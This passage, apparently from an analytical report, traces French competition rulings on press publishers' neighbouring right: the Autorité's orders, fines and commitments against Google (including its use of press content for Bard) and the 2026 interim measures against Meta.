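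The Autorité still found Google's estimate too low. The estimate left out searches that included a newspaper's name, and counting them would have raised the share to nearly 37%. It also drew on a sample of 200 sites that included foreign newspapers and a site about Algerian visas. By the Alliance's count, only 75 of those sites belonged to French press publishers. The Alliance calculated a share of 45.3% for its own members. Even by Google's figures, social networks supplied only 12.6% of visits, so publishers had no obvious replacement for the readers Google sent them.

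### Decision 20-MC-01

The magazine union SEPM complained to the Autorité on 15 November 2019. The Alliance, its four founding unions and the news agency AFP followed on 19 November. AFP's text and photographs mostly reached Google through the newspapers that bought them, so when those newspapers installed the tags, they in effect made the decision on AFP's behalf too.

All three asked for interim measures, and the Autorité granted them on 9 April 2020. Because the measures were interim, it had to show only that Google's conduct could be an abuse.

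The Autorité found that Google was likely to be dominant in general search in France. Google handled about 90% of monthly queries at the end of 2019, and its nearest competitor, Microsoft's Bing, about 5%. A new search engine would need very large investments in software, computing power and data. It would also start with few users, whereas Google's many users help it improve its results and advertising. Google did not contest the market definition or the shares, but argued that its position in search was unrelated to the conduct the publishers complained of. The Autorité answered with the traffic evidence, which suggested that publishers accepted a price of zero only because they could not replace the visits Google sent them.

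#### Unfair terms

To find that Google might have imposed unfair trading terms, the Autorité had to consider how Google had obtained the terms and whether they were reasonable. It had little difficulty with the first question, because Google had announced its policy to every publisher at once, a month before the law took effect, and had already ruled out paying them.

Google's main defence of the terms was that the EU directive gives publishers a right to refuse the use of their content but no right to be paid for it, so Google had complied by asking permission. The Autorité replied that the directive's recitals, which set out its aims, show that the EU legislature wanted publishers to be able to obtain appropriate payment. French law allows a publisher to license some content for free, but Parliament could hardly have intended all publishers to license everything for free, whatever it had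 cost them to produce.

Google also argued that news was worth almost nothing to it. News accounted for at most 3% of searches and brought in hardly any advertising, and the extracts sent publishers readers from whom they could earn money. The Autorité considered that Parliament had already decided that platforms should share more of the value, and that it was not entitled to reopen the question. It nevertheless listed several ways in which Google gained:

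- Some news searches do carry advertisements.
- News attracts people to the search engine, where they may stay, search for other things and leave data that Google can use.
- Google sells advertising services to publishers, so it also earns money when readers visit their sites.

An internal Google study found no revenue from extracts, but Google did not specify which revenues the study counted or hand over the data when the investigators asked. The Autorité was right to give the study little weight. Its own list, however, shows only that Google gained something from news and does not estimate how much.

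#### Discrimination

Discrimination usually means treating similar firms differently, but EU law also forbids treating different situations alike without a good reason. The factors that the 2019 act lists for setting payment vary from publisher to publisher, but Google had offered them all a price of zero without considering any of those factors.

This adds little to the finding on unfair terms, since both concerned a uniform price of zero. But it could matter in a dispute over prices above zero, because a flat rate for every title might face the same objection.

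#### Circumventing the law

The Autorité also suspected Google of defeating the purpose of the 2019 act without necessarily breaking it. The act lets a publisher grant a free licence, and Google had turned this exception into a general rule of paying nothing. Google had also withheld the information publishers needed to work out what they might be owed. The publishers were worse off than before the law, since Google could now use more of their content and still paid nothing.

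The Autorité was more cautious about headlines. The culture ministry thought the exception for "very short extracts" might not cover headlines at all, or might cover them only up to a certain length. The Autorité said only that it could not rule out a breach of the act and that Google had been wrong to assume every headline was exempt.

#### Google's justifications

Google said it never paid to index content, because payment would be incompatible with a neutral search engine. But it had paid AFP for text extracts and thumbnail images under a 2007 lawsuit settlement and a 2010 contract, both of which combined a lump sum with a share of advertising revenue. The Autorité added that refusing to pay was not neutral either, because publishers who would not license their content for free lost their previews and therefore clicks. Google acknowledged that fewer clicks could lower a page's ranking.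 This is a strong answer to Google's neutrality argument, though the AFP agreements do not prove that Google could pay thousands of publishers as easily as one agency.

Google also called its policy "natural, prudent and reasonable" given the uncertainty about the new law. The Autorité thought that a prudent dominant firm would have negotiated first. Finally, Google cited a 2015 decision by the German competition authority on Google's response to a similar right in Germany. The Autorité pointed out that the German authority had based its analysis on German law at the time and had said that a change in that law could lead to a different result.

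#### Serious and immediate harm

The French press's annual revenue had fallen by about €4 billion over roughly ten years, and Parliament had created the neighbouring right partly to help publishers survive. Google argued that it could not have caused a crisis that began before the law. It also said nothing had changed for publishers, since it had never paid them for extracts.

The Autorité avoided both objections by defining the harm narrowly, as publishers' loss of the chance to negotiate over a right that Parliament had just given them. They lost that chance in the month the right took effect. The Autorité did not blame Google for the decline of the press, so it did not have to calculate how much of that decline Google had caused.

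### What the Autorité ordered

The Autorité imposed seven obligations on Google, to last until its final decision on the complaints. The last column shows which ones Google had broken, according to the Autorité's 2021 findings.

| Order | What Google had to do | Breach found in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negotiate payment in good faith with any publisher, agency or collecting society that asked, for all use of protected content since 24 October 2019 | Yes |
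| 2 | Give them the information on use and revenue that the 2019 act requires | Yes |
| 3 | Keep displaying their content during the talks in the way they had chosen | No |
| 4 | Conduct the talks within three months of a request | No |
| 5 | Make sure that the talks did not affect how it indexed, ranked or presented their content | Yes |
| 6 | Make sure that the talks did not affect its other business with publishers and agencies | Yes |
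| 7 | Report to the Autorité within four weeks of the start of talks, and then every month | No |

The first order required Google to conclude the talks with an offer based on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The offer could be zero if the criteria in the act justified it. The Alliance and AFP had asked for an independent trustee to supervise the talks, but the Autorité required only reports from Google.

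The sixth order was meant to stop Google from paying a newspaper for the neighbouring right and then recovering the money through another contract, and from making publishers take another Google service as part of the deal. The Autorité had thus anticipated the subject of the next dispute fairly closely.

Google objected that the orders would force it to buy extracts it did not want. The Autorité doubted that the extracts were unwanted, since Google had been showing them in search results since 1998 and had just obtained permission to show longer ones. It also said that the orders only required Google to fairly share revenue from content it was already using.

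### The appeal

On 8 October 2020, the Paris court of appeal rejected Google's challenge to the orders. According to MLex's *Google's appeal against order to negotiate payment mechanism with publishers rejected* (2020), the court found the order to negotiate necessary, clear and proportionate, and did not accept that it amounted to an obligation to buy.

Google did obtain a clarification of the fifth order. The court added that Google could still improve its services and introduce new ones, provided that this did not directly or indirectly harm the publishers and agencies in the negotiations. The interim orders were to last only until a final decision, and the Autorité closed the case in 2022. If the clarification still applied, it would be very useful to the Alliance in its complaint about AI Overviews.

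The day before the ruling, Google announced that it accepted the principle of paying for the neighbouring right, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It said its talks with the Alliance could lead to a deal that treated publishers without discrimination and took account of each title's audience and its political and general reporting. The offer also covered participation in News Showcase, a new Google product.

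### How Showcase entered the talks

According to SiliconANGLE (2021), Showcase lets publishers present their news in panels on Google's services, with more control over how it appears than in ordinary results. It was the main part of a broader partnership that Google called Publisher Curated News.

SEPM, the Alliance and AFP had already gone back to the Autorité before the announcement, complaining between 30 August and 2 September 2020 that Google was disobeying the orders. The Autorité largely agreed in decision 21-D-17 of 12 July 2021, which it summarises in *On compliance with the injunctions issued against Google in Decision 20-MC-01* (2021).

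Throughout the talks, Google had treated payment for the extracts and photographs it was already showing as part of the new partnership. It wanted one licence for all of a publisher's content, at one overall sum that gave the neighbouring right no separate value. A publisher could not tell how much Google was paying for the existing use of its articles, or whether it was paying for that use at all.

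News Media Europe (2022), a publishers' lobby, pointed out that Google had also signed Showcase deals in Britain, which had no neighbouring right. Google was evidently willing to pay for Showcase even where it owed nothing for extracts, so a Showcase payment in France was not by itself evidence that Google was paying for the neighbouring right.

Showcase also gave participating publishers more visibility, so those who insisted on a separate price for existing uses risked appearing less prominently than competitors who had signed. For this reason the Autorité found that Google had broken the orders on neutrality as well as the order to negotiate in good faith. It accepted that Google was free to propose new partnerships, but said Google should have let publishers negotiate separately over what it was already using.

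In the Alliance's 2026 complaint, the publishers want to be paid for a new service separately from their old licences, whereas in 2020 they wanted to be paid for an old use separately from a new service. In both cases, they object that a single overall sum hides the price of the disputed use. The 2021 decision supports them on this point, although it concerned a service that publishers had to opt into, not one that includes them by default.

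### Whom Google would pay, and from what revenue

For most of the talks, Google also offered payment only to titles with official recognition as "political and general information", which excluded many magazines and specialist titles. Google later told a parliamentary hearing, according to the Assemblée nationale's record, that the 2019 act mentions this category and that the official label gave it a definite starting point. But the act treats the category as only one factor in setting the amount paid, and the Autorité described the law as unambiguous on this.

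During almost all of the negotiations, Google also refused to pay news agencies for content that appeared through their clients' sites. Google told Assemblée nationale members that when a search result contained AFP material, it was hard to know whether to pay AFP or the newspaper. The difficulty was real, but it concerned how to divide the money and was a poor reason for paying the agencies nothing.

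The Autorité also rejected the way Google counted its revenue. Google included only advertising revenue from search results pages that displayed protected content, leaving out Google News, Discover and all indirect revenue.

The choice of revenue base can affect how much publishers receive more than the percentage does. As an invented example, suppose the advertising on the relevant pages brings in €10 million, and Google earns another €40 million indirectly because it shows news. A 10% share would give publishers €1 million on Google's method and €5 million if the indirect revenue counts. To get €5 million on Google's method, they would have to negotiate a 50% share. In practice, the indirect revenue is the hardest part to estimate.

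Publishers could not make this estimate themselves, because the information Google gave them was incomplete, late or not specific to the publisher that received it. For most of the talks, it covered only the search engine. Publishers therefore could not connect Google's use of their articles with Google's revenue and its offer.

### The €500 million fine

The Autorité fined Google €500 million. It called the breaches exceptionally serious and found that Google had followed a "deliberate, elaborate and systematic strategy" of not complying with the first order. L'Echo du Mardi reports that this was the largest fine the Autorité had ever imposed for disobeying its orders, and its second largest on a single company.

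Google had already signed a framework agreement with the Alliance in January 2021, which somewhat weakens the claim that it refused to deal. The Autorité nevertheless disregarded any negotiations after the three-month deadline. This was strict but consistent with the reason for the deadline, since a late agreement could not show that Google had negotiated properly when it was supposed to. Google told the Assemblée nationale that the parties later suspended the agreement.

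The Autorité also ordered Google to offer the complainants payment for current uses of their content and to give them the information they needed to assess the offer. If a complainant formally asked to reopen talks, Google had two months to comply. After that, it would owe €300,000 per complainant for each day of delay, or up to €900,000 a day for all three.

After the two decisions, Google had to negotiate payment in good faith while the orders lasted, make an offer for existing uses and provide the figures behind it. But the Autorité never made a final finding that the 2019 display policy was an abuse. It closed the original cases in June 2022, when it accepted Google's commitments (Autorité de la concurrence, *L'Autorité accepte les engagements de Google*, 2022).

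The Autorité also did not set a price. Google had to count indirect revenue, but the Autorité did not determine how much of that revenue came from news or what share publishers should get. Google and a publisher could therefore both follow the orders and still disagree by millions of euros over the payment.

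## Google's 2022 commitments and the 2024 fine over Bard

The Autorité's 2020 orders were due to lapse once it ruled on the publishers' original complaints. Google avoided that ruling by offering commitments. It proposed a first version on 9 December 2021, six days after receiving the investigators' preliminary assessment. The Autorité consulted market participants and held a hearing in April 2022. Google then submitted four more versions and a final one on 9 May, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 24-D-03 of 15 March 2024* (2024). The Autorité made the final version binding on 21 June 2022, in decision 22-D-13.

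Google also withdrew its appeal against the €500 million fine, making the fine final. It agreed to comply with the 2020 orders, the appeal court's ruling on them and the 2021 decision, so the Autorité can still use those texts to interpret the commitments.

There are seven numbered commitments. The last column shows which ones Google had broken by October 2023, according to the Autorité's 2024 decision.

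| Commitment | What Google undertook to do | Breach found in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negotiate payment in good faith on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and make an offer | Yes |
| 2 | Hand over the information needed to assess the offer | Yes |
| 3 | Keep displaying content in the way the publisher had chosen during talks and arbitration | No |
| 4 | Make the offer within three months and accept arbitration if the talks fail | Yes |
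| 5 | Prevent the talks from affecting indexing, ranking and display | No |
| 6 | Prevent the talks from affecting its other business with the press | Yes |
| 7 | Let publishers and agencies with earlier agreements or offers start again | No |

### Who can use the commitments

Any publisher or news agency that holds the neighbouring right can ask Google to negotiate. As the Autorité de la concurrence announced in June 2022, this includes titles without official recognition as "political and general information" and agencies whose work appears in other companies' publications. Google's 2021 fine was partly for excluding both groups.

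Under the commitments, a publisher starts by filing a "complete request", which consists of an online form, some details about its business and a signed confidentiality agreement. If Google thinks the publisher is ineligible, an independent trustee can give an opinion that binds Google.

The seventh commitment lets organisations file a new request if they had already signed with Google, had received an offer, or were entitled to one under a framework agreement negotiated by their association. They can amend or end the old contract without penalty, and Google keeps paying the old rate until they do. Few seem to have been interested, as the trustee recorded the first such request only in its October 2023 report. By 18 August of that year, 38 organisations with 86 domain names had asked to negotiate under the commitments, and 23 of them had received an offer. Most of the French press presumably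 stayed on its earlier contracts.

### Which services and uses they cover

According to the Autorité's English translation of its 2024 decision, Google undertook to negotiate payment for "the display of protected content on its products and services". Only the French version is authentic, and the French wording seems a little broader. The Autorité's 2022 announcement described the duty as covering "toute reprise de contenus protégés sur ses services" (any reuse of protected content on its services), a phrase Google (2021) had used in its first draft. "Display" suggests that the publisher's own words or pictures appear on the screen, whereas "reprise" could more easily include other kinds of reuse.

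Neither phrase names particular services. The 2020 orders concerned Search, Google News and Discover, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. The basic data that Google must give publishers covers the same three services, but its duty to negotiate payment is not limited to them.

For publishers, "protected content" means the "texts, photos and videos incorporated in their Press Publications", except anything covered by the law's exceptions for links and very short extracts. For agencies, it means material that publishers reproduce unchanged or that the agencies themselves make available to the public.

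Under a separate rule, the talks exclude Showcase and any other "products and services that do not exist" when the publisher files its complete request, unless the publisher asks to include them. If it does, Google must negotiate independently over existing uses and set "a distinct amount of remuneration" for those uses. In its English slides on the commitments, the Autorité de la concurrence (2022) summarised this as keeping talks on existing uses separate from talks on Showcase "or whatever new Google service".

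The cut-off is the date of each publisher's request. Google launched its chatbot Bard in France in July 2023, so a magazine that filed that March would not have discussed Bard unless it had asked to, while one that filed in September would have filed after the launch. Similarly, a publisher that files a new request today does so after AI Overviews became available in France, but these are harder to classify because they are a new feature inside an old service.

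The Autorité accepted this rule to prevent a repeat of the Showcase talks, so the rule protects the price of the old uses. It helps the Alliance's 2026 complaint only indirectly, because a publisher that knows what Google pays for the old uses can work out what is left for a new one. The rule also leaves publishers to raise a new service themselves, which they can do only if they know Google is using their content for it.

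### From request to offer

Google has 10 working days after a complete request to provide a basic set of data, or 15 if it is negotiating with a group. The data includes how often each of the three services showed the publisher's content, how often users clicked on it, and what Google earned in France directly, indirectly and as an online advertising intermediary.

Google must help publishers estimate the indirect revenue by reporting what it earned from the next six searches a user made after seeing press content. For example, someone might search for news of a rail strike, see a newspaper's article and then look up car hire. The news search may carry no advertisements, but the car hire search probably does. Publishers cannot tell from the figures whether the user would have looked up car hire anyway.

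Publishers can also ask for further information, which Google must provide within 15 working days. If Google objects that a request is irrelevant or technically impossible, the trustee decides. Only the trustee and its experts see the most sensitive figures, such as Google's total advertising revenue in France. This is a sensible way to protect business secrets, but publishers must rely on the trustee to check the numbers that matter most.

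Google and the trustee review the list of data every year. The Autorité de la concurrence's web page for the decision, *Décision 22-D-13 du 21 juin 2022* (2022), includes a revised list from July 2024 and another that took effect on 31 March 2026.

Google must make an offer within three months. The Autorité accepts an offer of zero payment only when the publisher wants to grant a free licence or when the criteria in the 2019 act do not justify any payment. The offer must also provide for an update by 1 February each year, based on the previous year's use and revenue.

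If the talks fail, either side can ask an arbitral tribunal to set the payment under the criteria in the act. Publishers can have Google pay all the arbitrators' fees, including on appeal. Arbitration gave publishers a way to obtain a price, which the Autorité would not set, but no one had used it by October 2023. Publishers may have feared going to arbitration without enough data to challenge Google's figures, and they would still have had to pay their own lawyers.

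### Search ranking and other business

Google promised that neither the negotiations nor their outcome would affect how it indexes, ranks or displays a publisher's content. Its fifth commitment also includes the appeal court's 2020 clarification that Google could improve its services as long as this did not harm the publishers in the negotiations.

The commitment is narrower than the court's version, however. It forbids harm to publishers in ongoing talks only if the harm arises "because of or in connection with those negotiations". If Google launched a feature for all users and newspapers lost readers as a result, the publishers would have to show that their losses were connected to the talks. The Alliance could reply that Google also promised to comply with the court's ruling, which contains no such condition.

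Under the sixth commitment, the talks must not affect any other economic relationship between Google and the press. Google must negotiate payment for existing uses independently of any other commercial agreement. This commitment is broader than the rule on new services because it also covers relationships outside the negotiations. The Autorité later relied on it in the Bard case.

### The monitoring trustee

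The Autorité approved the consultancy Accuracy as trustee, and Google signed a contract with it in October 2022. Google pays the firm's fees. Accuracy supervises the talks and can hire experts in finance, technology or intellectual property. It reports to the Autorité every month and, in more detail, every quarter.

It can give opinions on whether an applicant is a press publisher or agency, whether a site contains protected content, and whether Google must answer a request for information. These opinions bind Google but not the publishers, who can still go to court. It also told the Autorité whether it thought Google was keeping its commitments. The Autorité is not bound by these assessments and judged Google more strictly.

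### How long the commitments last

The commitments took effect on 27 July 2022, when the Autorité notified Google of its decision. They last five years, until July 2027. The Autorité can renew them once, for another five years, by a decision that gives its reasons. It did not say in its announcement that it would need Google's consent. A renewal would extend the commitments to July 2032 and leave more time to enforce any order based on the Alliance's complaint.

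MLex reports that an official at a French authority said the commitments will be reviewed in 2027. The official presented them as an example of how "well-designed commitments" can catch new issues like AI, which suggests some attachment to them but is not a promise to renew them.

### The second fine

On 20 July 2023, the Autorité decided on its own initiative to examine whether Google was complying with its commitments. Bard had launched in France a week earlier, but Accuracy had been reporting problems with Google's offers since January. The investigators sent Google their report on 13 October 2023. Google agreed in December not to contest the breaches, and the Autorité adopted decision 24-D-03 on 15 March 2024. This was its fourth decision in the dispute in four years, according to *Related rights*, the Autorité de la concurrence's announcement of the fine.

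The Autorité interprets commitments strictly, but judges compliance in light of their purpose. It first checks whether the firm did what the commitments required and then, where appropriate, whether its conduct still raised the concerns that led to them. A firm cannot defend itself by arguing that a commitment is hard to carry out, because it proposed the commitment itself, and keeping some commitments does not excuse breaking others.

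#### How Google calculated its offers

Google calculated a total for the whole press and then divided it among the publishers. For Search, it sampled 1% of French search traffic between July 2020 and June 2021. It identified results pages that showed press content and split each page's advertising revenue equally among the unpaid results. If a page earned €1 and three of its ten unpaid results came from eligible press sites, €0.30 went into the base for calculating payments. Google offered publishers a percentage of this base. The Autorité keeps that percentage confidential.

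Discover did not carry advertising in France at the time, so Google estimated its value from countries where it did. It based its figure for Google News on the Discover estimate. It then added a lump sum for "other indirect revenues", calculated as a percentage of the payments for Search, Discover and News.

Google divided the total according to each site's share of visits from search engines, as estimated by SimilarWeb, a commercial tool for measuring web traffic. It paid a higher rate to titles officially recognized as political and general information.

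#### Revenue left out

The Autorité objected mainly to the lump sum for indirect revenue. In 2020, the appeal court had held that Google benefited from press content through some direct advertising revenue and, "above all", because the content made its search engine more attractive. The Autorité took this to mean that indirect revenue was the larger share. Yet Google's lump sum for all publishers was less than 1% of its 2022 advertising revenue from Search in France, and only a marginal part of what it offered them.

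The Autorité also used Google's data on search sessions. Users searched more in sessions that included a visit to Google News or Discover, and these sessions brought in more revenue on average than sessions that did not. The revenue difference was more than a percentage that the Autorité published only as a range, 50% to 60%.

This evidence does not establish that news causes the extra revenue, because people who use Google a great deal may both read more news there and click on more advertisements. Google maintained that it had no proof of a causal link. The Autorité's better legal answer was that Google had promised to comply with the court's ruling and could not reopen the question. Still, the court did not give a figure, and the phrase "above all" gives little guidance on how to divide a large sum of money.

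Google also excluded results that showed only a headline, which made up 20% to 30% of all appearances in Google News in September 2022. The Autorité objected to this blanket exclusion and wanted a case-by-case test, for instance a minimum number of characters. It did not rule that every headline is protected.

Finally, Google left out revenue from users who went on from press content to YouTube, and services such as Maps, Finance and Trends, which also displayed protected content. The Autorité expected Google to look beyond Search, News and Discover, which bears on the meaning of "products and services".

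#### Unequal treatment

Google divided the money according to visits, ignoring how much it used each publisher's content. If two magazines each received 50,000 visits a month from search engines, but Google showed one's articles a million times and the other's three million times, it would have paid them the same, before any bonus for political and general information. The Autorité considered this discriminatory because it treated publishers in different situations alike.

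The Autorité made a similar objection to Google's equal split of revenue among the results on a page. Users click the first result 20% to 30% of the time and the fourth at most 5% of the time, so results contribute unequally to the page's value. Google replied that taking position into account would greatly reduce payments, because press results often appear near the bottom. Google (2024) said in its proposed corrective measures that it was ready to make the change but did not recommend it.

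The Autorité then accepted that a method more favourable to all publishers was not objectionable in itself. Its reasoning is a little awkward, since it criticised the equal split as unfair but accepted it because a fairer one would have cost publishers money. In principle, Google could keep the total payment unchanged and use position only to divide it among publishers.

Google also paid nothing to publications whose share came to less than €100. The Autorité found no basis for this threshold in the commitments or the act.

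#### Missing data

Google had promised the trustee that it would send every publisher an offer together with a note explaining its method. It sent the note to the news site Atlantico more than three months after the offer, and to the publisher of the magazine Le Nouveau Détective more than four months after the contract was signed. Humanoid, which publishes the technology sites Numerama and Frandroid, never received the note.

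Even with the note, publishers could not reproduce the calculation. Google would tell a publisher its own SimilarWeb traffic on request, but not the total for all publishers, so a site with 200,000 visits could not tell whether its share was 0.1% or 0.2%. When the publisher Scrineo asked for traffic data, Google again left out the total. The investigators tried to work out the total from several of Google's offers based on the same method and year, and got different figures when they should have matched.

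The rest of the data was also of little help, because most of it was not used in the calculation and some of it covered a different period. Google had not told publishers that its 1% sample of traffic contained only 0.8% of its Search revenue, or that it had applied a multiplier to correct this. For the six searches that followed a display of press content, Google reported only the revenue it attributed to that content, although it had committed to report all of the revenue from those searches.

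The Alliance told the investigators that the Autorité's decisions had significantly improved transparency, but that it still knew little about what Google earned from French users. The publisher of Le Nouveau Détective called the offers "indecipherable".

Most of the contracts Google signed under the commitments either did not mention the annual update or applied it only to the Search component. Google therefore froze the payments for Discover, News and indirect revenue, even though its own estimates for all three had risen.

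Accuracy had concluded that Google met the deadline because it sent its offers within three months. The Autorité disagreed because the fourth commitment requires an offer that complies with the first, and Google's offers did not. By that reasoning, almost any defect in an offer breaks both commitments.

#### Google and the trustee

The Autorité also found that Google had failed to cooperate with Accuracy. In November 2022 Google introduced an automated system for handling requests, offers and contracts, and Accuracy learned of it in passing almost three weeks later. Google refused to share an expert report on eligibility with the publishers it had judged ineligible, who arguably needed it most. Google also pressed Accuracy to raise any suspected breach with the company before telling the Autorité. The Autorité inferred that Google wanted time to change its behaviour before the investigators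 found out.

### What Google did with Bard

Google launched Bard, a chatbot separate from its search results page, in France on 13 July 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. Google used press content to build and run it. The company trained PaLM 2, the language model behind Bard, partly on datasets that included material from the websites of publishers and agencies. The investigators asked whether this material was French or foreign, but Google did not specify. Bard also sent queries to Google Search and used the results to ground its answers.

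Google said that a filter, the "recitation checker", removed any draft answer with recognisable content from press sites. If the filter worked perfectly, Bard would have passed on the facts in an article but not the article's wording. The investigators' tests partly fit this account. Bard could summarise the day's news and name the French and foreign outlets it had drawn on. When the investigators asked for an extract from an article, Bard gave the publisher, the date, a made-up title and a summary. But the Alliance supplied screenshots of Bard showing extracts from the press, including headlines.

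#### Whom Google failed to inform

In March 2024, the Autorité de la concurrence announced that Google had not told the publishers, the agencies or the Autorité itself that it was using press content in this way. Google was collecting data to train PaLM 2 while it negotiated the commitments with the Autorité, and did not mention it. The Alliance was convinced that Google had trained Bard on its members' articles but could only test this by questioning the chatbot. Konbini, an online news publisher that signed a contract with Google during this period, said that the two had never discussed Bard, so it had had no chance to accept or refuse.

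The Autorité held that Google had broken the duty of transparency in the first commitment by not telling publishers what it was using and when.

#### Why the missing opt-out mattered

Until 28 September 2023, publishers could keep their articles out of the Bard chatbot only by blocking Google's crawler, which would also have removed their pages from Search, Discover and Google News.

Publishers were negotiating payment for those services. A newspaper that withdrew from them to keep its articles out of Bard would have lost its readers from Google and the displays for which Google owed it money. Publishers therefore had little choice but to let Google use their content in the chatbot, and they could not bargain over that permission. The Autorité found that Google had linked the use of content in Bard to the services under negotiation, in breach of the sixth commitment.

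In September Google introduced Google-Extended, which was meant to let publishers opt out of Bard without affecting their place in Search. When the investigators tested it on 10 October, the broadcaster TF1 had opted out two of its sites, but Bard still gave a detailed answer about TF1's main news and cited both sites as its sources. The Autorité considered that the opt-out was still not working satisfactorily, although this was a single test less than two weeks after the launch.

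The Alliance cannot simply repeat this argument against AI Overviews, because publishers with access to the 2026 setting can opt out of them and stay in the ordinary results. It complains instead that publishers who opt out still lose visibility. The Autorité said in 2024 that it would watch the "possible consequences" of opting out, as well as whether the opt-out worked.

### What the Autorité declined to decide

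The Autorité left open whether the neighbouring right covers the use of press publications in an AI service, writing that this question "has not yet been settled". It also said that its finding on transparency did not prejudge whether Bard used "protected content within the meaning of the Commitments".

The 2024 decision therefore left open whether the law protected publishers against what Google did with Bard, and whether the duty to negotiate payment applied. It did not order Google to pay publishers for Bard or to make them an offer. The same questions remain undecided for training, grounding, and summaries that copy none of a publisher's words.

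This makes the finding on transparency somewhat hard to follow. Google's first commitment covers negotiating payment for protected content. If Bard did not use any, it is unclear why Google had to tell publishers about it during those negotiations. The reason is probably that publishers need to know about a use before they can argue that it is protected, and the Autorité did fault Google for depriving them of that knowledge. But the Autorité did not spell out its reasoning. Because Google settled, it did not challenge the finding, and the Autorité said it would only describe the practices. The Alliance can cite the finding, but Google has not yet contested it in an adversarial case.

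The Autorité later wrote in its 2024 activity report, under the heading *Competition & AI*, that the decision stressed the importance of guaranteeing publishers "fair remuneration and control" over the use of their works by AI systems. The decision supports the part about control, but it leaves the question of remuneration for AI uses open.

### The €250 million settlement

Under French law, a firm that does not contest the objections can negotiate a range for its fine, and the Autorité then sets the amount within that range. Google accepted such a range on 22 December 2023, without acknowledging culpability, and its representative confirmed the agreement at a hearing in January. The Autorité set the fine at €250 million.

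The fine was less than 1% of the legal maximum, which was €26.86 billion, or 10% of the Alphabet group's 2022 turnover. The Autorité called the breaches serious. They had lasted almost fifteen months, affected four of the seven commitments as well as the duty to cooperate, and undermined a system that Google had proposed. The Autorité did not divide the fine among the breaches, so we can't tell how much of it was for Bard. Most of the decision is about how Google calculated and explained its payments.

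The Star's *French competition watchdog hits Google with 250 million euro fine* (2024) reports Google's public complaint that it could not tell "which way the wind will blow next". Google had some grounds for this where the Autorité had left a question open, as with headlines and AI. The complaint is much less convincing for contracts that lacked an annual update, or notes that arrived after the publisher had signed, since Google had promised the annual update in its own commitments and had promised the trustee that the notes would arrive before signing.

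Google also proposed corrective measures. On payment, it said it would:

- drop the €100 threshold
- divide the money according to its own records of how often it displayed each publisher's content, instead of SimilarWeb's estimates of visits
- make the total for indirect revenue at least equal to the total for direct revenue from Search
- calculate the Discover payment directly, as it did for Search
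- include other services that might display protected content

The change to indirect revenue could be worth the most. In a hypothetical example, Google offers the press €10 million for Search and €4 million for Discover and News together, then adds 10% of the total, or €1.4 million, for indirect revenue. Under the new rule, the amount for indirect revenue would be at least €10 million, raising the whole offer from €15.4 million to at least €24 million. The new way of dividing the money also matters for AI answers, since a publisher's share would no longer fall just because its readers clicked less often than other publishers' readers.

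Google also promised to provide better information by using all its search records instead of a 1% sample, matching the data to the period of the offer, explaining each offer individually and including headline-only results in its data. The Autorité took note of these measures but warned that they did not change the commitments, and that Google could face another penalty if the measures proved insufficient.

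Google said it would give publishers a "narrative summary" of how it used press content to run Bard, and later Gemini, in France, and information about the tools for controlling that use. It did not offer figures or payment for the use.

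## The 2026 orders against Meta

The Alliance had more success against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, than in the Bard case, which ended without a ruling that Google owed publishers anything for AI uses. On 8 July 2026, less than ten months after the Alliance complained, the Autorité imposed interim measures that require Meta to negotiate and to hand over the figures the Alliance needs to bargain. When Google launched AI Overviews in France two weeks later, the Alliance had a recent example of what it could ask for.

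### The 2021 agreement

The Alliance and Meta signed a framework agreement on 24 December 2021, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. Meta paid a lump sum for the period since October 2019 and bought two licences for 2022 to 2024. The "existing services" licence covered the use of articles on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The other licence covered Facebook News, a separate tab for journalism, and accounted for most of the money. The amounts are confidential.

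To set the payments, Meta ranked each newspaper's site by its Facebook followers and mobile traffic, and for existing services also by likes, comments and reactions. Each rank carried a fixed sum that was not calculated from Meta's revenue and was higher for titles officially recognised as political and general information.

The Alliance knew the weaknesses of this arrangement, which a presentation to its board in October 2021 listed as concessions: Meta would not fully disclose Facebook's French revenue, the payments were not directly linked to that revenue, and the criteria were only partly transparent. The Alliance accepted because it considered the total amount satisfactory at the time. Meta could fairly reply that the Alliance began to insist on transparency when the payments fell, although the Alliance did not waive its right to the information for the next contract by giving it up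 for this one.

Meta closed Facebook News in France in December 2023. The Facebook News licence expired at the end of 2024, and the existing services licence expired on 31 January 2025.

### The failed renewal

Talks on a new agreement began in September 2024. In January 2025, Meta offered to extend the existing services licence for three months at the old rate. The Alliance declined, partly because the offer did not replace the money from Facebook News. From 1 February 2025, its members received nothing from Meta for the neighbouring right.

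Meta made four offers. It based the first two on an experiment in late 2024 that replaced news previews on Facebook with plain blue links for a sample of French users. After two weeks, Meta compared how often these users and other users opened Facebook.

The following invented figures show how Meta turned the result into a price. Suppose Facebook earns €1 billion a year in France and the users who saw plain links made 1% fewer visits. Meta would value the previews at €10 million. Meta was willing to pay only for links posted by ordinary users, so if those links accounted for half of this value, €5 million would remain. If the Alliance's members made up 40% of the French press on Facebook, their share would be €2 million. Meta then applied a multiplier, which it called a "good-faith adjustment", and a bonus for political and general information.

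The calculated payment depends on the measured fall in visits, and would double if the fall were 2% instead of 1%. The Alliance could check Meta's arithmetic but not the experiment, because Meta did not explain how it chose the sample or why two weeks was long enough. Two weeks seems short for users to change their habits. Meta had a better reason for testing previews instead of removing news altogether, because the law does not let publishers charge for links.

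Meta abandoned this method for its last two offers and started from the 2021 price of the existing services licence. It did not explain why that price was still appropriate.

The Alliance also struggled to get the data for its own method. At a meeting in February 2025, Meta read out the figures behind its offer but blacked them out in the slides it sent afterwards. Meta took more than nine months to provide the 2024 French revenues of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and gave only ranges when it did so on 11 September 2025. The Alliance complained to the Autorité five days later. By the Autorité's hearing in April 2026, Meta had still not said how often it displayed the publishers' content or how often users clicked on it.

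The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 26-MC-02 du 8 juillet 2026* (2026) deals with the parallel complaint by the collecting society DVP. DVP had reached its first deal with Meta only in June 2024, after nine offers, and the deal expired at the end of that year. Unlike the Alliance, DVP managed to make a counter-offer, using a survey of 2,500 social network users and its own estimates of market shares. Meta accused DVP of obstruction, but the Autorité answered that DVP could hardly be faulted for refusing offers it had no means of assessing.

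### Meta's position in the market

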